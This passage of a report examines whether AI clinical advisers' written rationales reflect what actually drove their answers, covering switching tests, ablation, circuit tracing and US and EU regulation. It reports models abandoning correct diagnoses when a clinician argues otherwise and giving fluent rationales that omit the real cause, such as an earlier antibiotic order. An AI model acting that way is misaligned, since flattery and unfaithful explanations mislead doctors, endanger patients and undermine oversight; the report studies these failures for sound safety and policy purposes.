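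Arguing with a model is an even less reliable check. The researchers had a simulated clinician argue for the right diagnosis when the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one when the model was right. GPT-4o changed its answer 100% of the time when the clinician was right and 97% of the time when the clinician was wrong. If a doctor and the model are equally likely to be right when they disagree, and GPT-4o then switches to the doctor's diagnosis, the doctor has about a 51% chance of being right (100/197). GPT-5 with reasoning switched on changed its answer about 27% of the time when the clinician was right and 6% or 7% of the time when the clinician was wrong. A switch by GPT-5 would therefore raise the doctor's chance to about 80%, but it usually kept its wrong answer when the clinician was right.

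These results suggest asking for the model's view before giving one's own. AI Consult, the tool in the Nairobi clinics, works in the opposite order, reviewing notes in which the clinician may already have entered a diagnosis. This keeps the tool from influencing the clinician's first diagnosis, but that diagnosis can influence the tool. Software could avoid both problems by sending the model the notes without the diagnosis, then comparing the model's diagnosis with the clinician's. A simpler remedy is to tell the model that the clinician is unsure. When Lopez and colleagues did this, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash named the right diagnosis as often as they had without the misleading input, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so slightly more often.

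### Changing a fact and running the model again

A doctor who suspects that an earlier antibiotic order led a model to diagnose pneumonia can delete the order and resubmit the notes. This is ablation applied to one patient. Unlike a citation or a second opinion, it tests what caused the answer, and the result doesn't depend on the model's explanation of itself. It can also test a claim in that explanation, such as the earlier claim that a model would have recommended surgery if the dementia entry had been absent.

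To do the test properly, the doctor has to start a new conversation, since the old one still contains the deleted fact, and find every mention of that fact in the record. As in the tests on exam questions, the answer may stay the same only because another finding was enough to support it, or it may change by chance. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, changed its answer after 16% of Bolla and colleagues' harmless rewordings.

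Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that the antibiotic order was decisive, and that removing a decisive fact changes the answer 90% of the time. If the answer changes after one deletion, the chance that the order was decisive is:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.16) ≈ 58%

If the doctor rewords the notes and deletes the order again, and the answer changes again, the chance rises to about 89%, provided the two results are independent. So testing even a simple suspicion takes several runs, and the doctor must already have thought of the right fact.

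Few doctors have time during a consultation to change a model's input and run the case again, and some products don't let them edit the input. So far, researchers have mostly run these tests on exam questions. A developer could automate the most useful tests, for example by running each case with and without earlier clinicians' diagnoses and warning the doctor when the advice differs. The warning would show that the advice depended on someone else's opinion, but not which version was right.

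Images need another approach, because a photograph has no line to delete. In 2023, DeGrave and colleagues used image-generating models to alter pictures of skin until a classifier changed its prediction between melanoma and a harmless lookalike. Dermatologists then described what differed between the versions. Across five classifiers, this showed that the models relied partly on features dermatologists also use, such as the mole's pigment pattern, and partly on features the models shouldn't use, such as the picture's colour balance and the texture of the surrounding skin.

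This method reveals more than a heat map, which shows where the model responded but not what it responded to. Its weakness is that the program generating the images may change several features at once, and a dermatologist may describe the most familiar one when the classifier responded to another. The method also requires specialists and many images, so it is better suited to an audit before a product goes on sale than to a decision about one patient.

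### Tracing the computation

Researchers can also look for the causes of an answer inside the network. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a method for doing this, described in *Circuit Tracing*, and applied it to the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers build a replacement model by swapping some of the network's parts for ones that imitate them but are easier to interpret. The new parts contain features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as a disease. The researchers then draw a graph of which features influenced which others in producing a particular answer.

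One test was a medical case in which a pregnant woman had pain in the upper right of her abdomen, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests. The model had to choose one further symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were disturbed vision and protein in the urine, both signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The trace showed that features for pre-eclampsia became active before the model had written any diagnosis, and that they led to features for those two signs. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disease were also active.

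The researchers then suppressed the pre-eclampsia features. The model's most likely answer changed to loss of appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. This is good evidence, independent of the model's own account, that the model had considered pre-eclampsia and that this led to its question. In principle, a trace could also reveal that two findings were each enough for a diagnosis, which deleting one fact at a time can miss.

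But Anthropic acknowledged that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short and simple prompts, and that some of what it showed might come from the tools rather than the model. Each trace took a person several hours. The researchers reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which were far shorter than a hospital record.

Researchers have no accepted figure for how much of a 2026 model's computation such methods can explain, and medical applications remain coarse. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* maps roughly where five models store knowledge about ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs. In Llama 3.3 70B, one of the five, most of the medical processing happened in the first half of the layers. This map may help researchers decide where to look, but a doctor couldn't use it to learn why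 the model recommended a drug for a particular patient.

Outsiders also need a model's weights to trace it, and hospitals that use a commercial model over the internet usually don't have them. The developer would then have to do the tracing, so the check would be independent of the model's explanation but not of the company selling the model. Even a perfect trace of how the model reached a diagnosis wouldn't establish whether the diagnosis was correct.

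### How did the system do on similar patients?

A hospital can also set the explanation aside and show the doctor how often the system has been right for similar patients. This figure comes from recorded outcomes, so a well-written explanation can't inflate it. When deciding how to treat someone on beta-blockers, for example, the doctor would see the system's accuracy for that group from the subgroup audit described earlier.

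Based on a controlled study of 272 people, *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends that designers of clinical software show users the system's accuracy on similar cases. According to the paper's summary, doing so improved decisions and was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident", while showing overall accuracy did not improve decisions.

In *Beyond Predictions*, a non-medical study, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked American adults recruited online to predict whether people in a Californian survey earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions, and four of the five groups received advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

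| What people saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people with no AI. Showing people the AI's accuracy on similar cases therefore helped, but people shown its ordinary confidence score, which is much easier to produce, did slightly better on average.

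The results fit the claim about confident mistakes less well. The researchers chose the AI's eight mistakes so that both signals gave a useful warning for four of them and looked reassuring for the other four. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, people who saw either signal were less likely to follow the wrong advice when the signals gave a warning, but more likely to follow it when the signals looked reassuring. People who saw accuracy on similar cases followed those confident mistakes slightly less often than people who saw confidence scores, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study gives no good reason to expect either signal to protect people from a mistake it fails to flag.

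The researchers' definition of "similar" helps explain such failures. They trained a decision tree to predict when the AI would be wrong, and treated everyone who landed on the same branch as similar. On a balanced set of cases, where guessing would be right half the time, the tree was right 66% of the time. The tree had found some of the conditions under which the AI fails, but it couldn't tell many of the AI's mistakes from its successes.

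After every answer, including those in the ten practice rounds, participants also learned whether they had been right, so they could work out how far to trust each signal. A doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was correct, or never learn. Doctors also know far more about their patients than the participants knew about strangers' incomes, which could make the signal less necessary or easier to use well.

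A hospital could use its own records to test the idea on a risk score with a fixed list of inputs. Testing it on a language model that answers free-text questions is harder, because someone has to decide which past questions count as similar and find out which answers were right.

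## Does an explanation written by the system satisfy the law?

US law gives developers a reason to attach explanations to clinical software. If a doctor can check the basis of a program's advice, the program may not count as a medical device, which would exempt it from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress wrote that test in 2016, when no software could produce a fluent medical argument on request. European law also requires explanations, but its duties differ in who must explain and to whom.

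### Four criteria in the Cures Act

The 21st Century Cures Act excludes some decision support from the legal definition of a device. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which it added, the developer must intend the software:

1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from monitoring equipment
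2. to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a practice guideline
3. to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition
4. to enable that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient

The FDA classifies decision support software as "non-device" if it meets all four criteria, and regulates the rest as devices (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). A program that reads chest X-rays is a device, however well it explains its output, because it fails the first criterion. A language model that reads only the radiologist's written report could still qualify as non-device.

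Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but its developer has to meet the requirements for devices, which often include FDA review before sale. In effect, the Act lets an explanation that doctors can check take the place of official review. That gives the developer of a language model a commercial reason to attach a rationale, whether or not it is faithful.

### What the FDA asks developers to disclose

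The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the criteria. The current version dates from 29 January and replaced one issued on 6 January. It isn't binding, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in other ways, but the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- its purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it and how good it has to be
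- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested it, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the particular patient, including any data that are missing or unexpected

The FDA wants this background even when the software is complex or proprietary. It also asks developers to put the most useful information first, so that users aren't overloaded.

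A language model can't supply most of the information on the FDA's list by writing a rationale, even a well-argued one with accurate citations. The rationale might mention the patient's fever and white-cell count, which would help with the last item. But clinical study results exist only if somebody has done the studies, and the developer decides the intended use.

### One recommendation, or no time to check

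The FDA interprets the third criterion as covering advice but not directives. A ranked list of treatments qualifies, while a specific diagnosis or treatment order normally doesn't. If the software recommends a single option because only one is clinically appropriate, and it meets all the other criteria, the FDA "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", which means it could still apply the device rules but doesn't plan to. One of its examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

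This exception is hard to apply to a general language model, because whether only one option is appropriate depends on the patient, and a developer can't know in advance every case the model will see. A model that wrongly rules out heart failure will also present pneumonia as the only reasonable diagnosis.

The FDA doesn't think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. It adds that urgency makes automation bias worse. The 6 January version had moved the urgency test from the third criterion to the fourth but left a stray reference behind, which the National Law Review suspected was an oversight. The 29 January version corrected this by deleting references to time-critical decisions on two pages.

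Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical", and the agency's examples give only a rough idea. Software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart attacks and strokes can escape enforcement, as can software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. Software that predicts the risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next 24 hours can't. But the FDA also treats a program that uses daily readings to predict hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical, although the admission might be days away. It lists software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device too, which seems to describe the alerts hospitals build on the Epic Sepsis Model. Adding a written rationale to such alerts would not change their legal category.

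### Medical grounds, or what produced the output?

The guidance mentions AI only as one of several methods a developer might summarise, and none of its examples is a language model. The FDA doesn't explain how to describe the intended use of a tool that accepts any question, or whether a developer has to repeat the validation when the underlying model changes. It also doesn't address whether text written by the model can count as the "basis" of a recommendation.

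In a variation on the earlier example, the model receives the radiologist's written report on the woman with pneumonia instead of her X-ray. It lists pneumonia as the most likely of three diagnoses, cites her fever, her white-cell count and the patch described in the report, and links to a guideline. But the antibiotic order from the evening before actually drove its answer. Her doctor has time to read everything on the screen.

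If "basis" means the medical grounds for the recommendation, the software probably meets the criterion, provided the developer has made the other disclosures. The Act's stated aim is that the professional should not rely primarily on the software, and a doctor who examines the woman, reads the guideline and agrees with the diagnosis is relying on her own judgement. The word "independently" also fits this reading, since no doctor can independently review a language model's calculation. Some of the FDA's examples support it too. The agency accepts a program that matches patients with kidney failure to treatment guidelines and shows which criteria each patient meets. It rejects a program that ranks treatments for depression but leaves out medical evidence, because it neither provides the full reports of the clinical studies nor identifies the ones that best match the patient.

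If "basis" means what produced the output, the software fails, because the doctor sees nothing on the screen about the role of the antibiotic order. The Act refers to the basis for the recommendations that the software presents, and an argument the software didn't use, even a good one, is arguably not the basis for them. The FDA example that best supports this reading is a hypothetical program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The agency rejects the program partly because the doctor can't find out "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". The FDA also thinks it helps doctors to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient.

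For older software, the two meanings usually referred to the same thing. A program that applies a kidney guideline can display it, which shows the doctor both the medical grounds for the advice and what produced it. But a language model can cite a guideline even if it would have given the same advice without it, as probably happened often in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study.

Both readings have weaknesses. The medical reading rewards persuasive writing, because the Act's test is what the developer intends doctors to be able to do, not what they do in practice. It also assumes that the doctor can see everything relevant, although models' explanations often leave out a cue that decided the answer. The causal reading requires more than the FDA seems to expect. The agency accepts a summary of the general approach, at a level of detail that suits the user, and never asks for a test of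 what caused each output. Applied strictly, the causal reading would classify nearly every machine-learning tool as a device. Its supporters could reply that the FDA should see evidence for those tools.

The medical reading fits the purpose of the Act better, at least when the doctor can verify the whole argument. But that reading is hard to reconcile with the mammogram example, so a developer who relies on a fluent rationale alone is taking a legal risk. It would be safer to show the doctor every piece of the record that the software sent to the model, and to publish tests of which kinds of information change the model's answers. In the woman's case, the doctor would at least see that the model had received the antibiotic order, and could find out whether such orders tend to change its answers.

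### The health-records rule that ends in December

A separate US rule required information about the model as a whole. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health-record software, and hospitals rely on that certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC's final rule, HTI-1 (ONC, 2024), changed the certification criteria for decision support. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users access to 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule's withdrawal. These include who built and funded the tool, what data it learned from, how its developer validated it and how well it performs.

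In a comment letter, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. The comparison also shows their limits, because a hospital could learn from the attributes that a sepsis model uses antibiotic orders, but a doctor couldn't learn whether an antibiotic order had raised a particular patient's score. HTI-1 therefore never required a language model or any other tool to explain individual recommendations.

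ONC has withdrawn the requirement as part of a wider deregulation. It published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. The removal takes effect on 28 December (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). Developers will no longer have to display source attributes or keep them up to date, and ONC will no longer require them to manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The final rule removed 14 of the programme's 60 criteria instead of the 34 proposed, but it still removed all the source attribute requirements.

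Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC gave three reasons for the removal. Clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, compliance was costly, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. A large majority of commenters opposed the removal. Some replied that the labels' real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, not doctors at the bedside. That seems right, because deciding whether to trust a tool at all depends on its validation and training data, which are best studied by someone with weeks to do it. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, but a small hospital may have little power to insist.

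### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its main duties to high-risk systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it currently does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A general chatbot whose maker doesn't offer it for medical use is usually not a medical device, even if doctors consult it. But under Article 25, a hospital that turns such a chatbot into a high-risk system can take on its provider's legal duties.

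Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the "deployer", such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output.

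Neither article requires a written reason for every recommendation or gives the patient a right to one. A self-explanation could help a provider comply, but it might also do the opposite. If it leads doctors to think that the model based its recommendation on the woman's lungs when it had followed a colleague's prescription, it makes the output harder to interpret correctly.

Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the system's use must be listed in Annex III of the Act. In health care, the listed uses include assessing emergency calls, triaging emergency patients, deciding who is eligible for public health services, and setting prices for health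 insurance. The Copenhagen model for detecting cardiac arrest would probably be covered, but an ordinary diagnostic tool in a clinic would not be.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, so it appears to apply from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But it applies only to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, so patients may not be able to use it until December 2027.

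Articles 13 and 14 may never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) proposed changes to the device rules that would move devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B. The 2026 amendments have already moved machinery there, and they require the Commission to write the high-risk duties into the machinery rules instead. If the proposal for medical devices becomes law, doctors' access to explanations will depend on whether the EU also writes those duties into the device rules.

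### Explaining an automated decision under data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already contains a duty to explain. Article 15(1)(h) lets a person subject to an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). In that case, a mobile-phone company had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk.

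The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula that she could not be expected to understand nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have led to a different result. If the company thought an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

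The words "actually applied" suggest that the law requires an account of what caused the decision, rather than a justification for it. A company could not comply by listing good reasons to refuse someone credit if its software had used different ones. There would therefore need to be some evidence that a language model's rationale matches what the model did. The Court's suggestion about different data amounts to a counterfactual explanation, which a hospital could test by ablation, as with the mistaken dementia entry.

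This duty applies to few clinical recommendations, because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A decision normally falls outside the article if a doctor weighs the system's advice before making it. But in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. By the same logic, a triage score that staff follow almost every time could count as an automated decision, even if a nurse is nominally in charge.

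| Rule | Who receives the explanation | Reach in medicine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Hospital or other deployer | High-risk systems, including most diagnostic software | December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (devices) |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing the system | Same as Article 13 | Same as Article 13 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | Some decisions only, such as emergency triage | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice |
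| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Person affected | Automated decisions with significant effects | May 2018 |

### If the patient is harmed

None of these rules settles who is liable when the advice is wrong. In a US malpractice claim, the court generally asks whether the clinician acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have in the same situation. A rationale shown on the screen is part of that situation and can help either side.

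Suppose the doctor treating the man with heart failure accepts the model's diagnosis of pneumonia, and the patient gets worse. The rationale helps the doctor's defence if it cited accurate facts and a current guideline, and if the notes show that the doctor checked them and examined the patient. It hurts the defence if a competent colleague would have questioned something in it. An expert witness could point out that hazy lung bases and breathlessness fit heart failure just as well, and that both findings were on the doctor's screen. A wrong maximum dose in a rationale would hurt the defence in the same way. Without a rationale, the doctor could argue that no mistake was visible, but it would be hard to justify following unexplained advice unless the system had a good record.

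The Cures Act could make this defence harder. It exempts software from FDA regulation on the understanding that doctors will review the software's advice and not rely primarily on it. A patient's lawyer might cite that expectation as a sign of what a careful doctor should have done, although the Act doesn't set the standard for malpractice.

Overriding good advice carries a different risk. If a doctor withholds antibiotics from the woman with pneumonia and she deteriorates, the software's log may contain a written warning with reasons. If the software makes clinicians acknowledge serious alerts, as AI Consult does, the log will also record that the doctor saw the warning. The doctor's best protection would be a short note explaining the disagreement. Overriding an alert is not necessarily careless, because even AI Consult's red alerts were occasionally unsafe or inappropriate.

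Records of earlier overrides could also help a clinician who rejected a recommendation. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to log the alerts their staff override and the outputs they reverse, and cites a Medicare pilot that uses AI to decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human review raised that to 84%, so reviewers reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals. Those decisions were about coverage, but a hospital with similar figures for a clinical tool would find it hard to blame a doctor simply for disagreeing with the tool.

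A court judges a doctor by what the doctor could reasonably have known, so whether the rationale was faithful matters less in a claim against the doctor than in one against the developer. In most US states, the maker of a drug or device can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, and a software developer might argue that it met the same duty by giving the doctor a detailed rationale. The doctor could answer that the rationale left out the antibiotic order, the one thing that would have raised doubts.

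In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 makes developers liable for defective software much as manufacturers are for defective physical goods. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. An expert could also rerun the man's case without the antibiotic order to see whether the diagnosis changed, but only if the hospital had kept everything it sent to the model and the developer still had the version that gave the advice.
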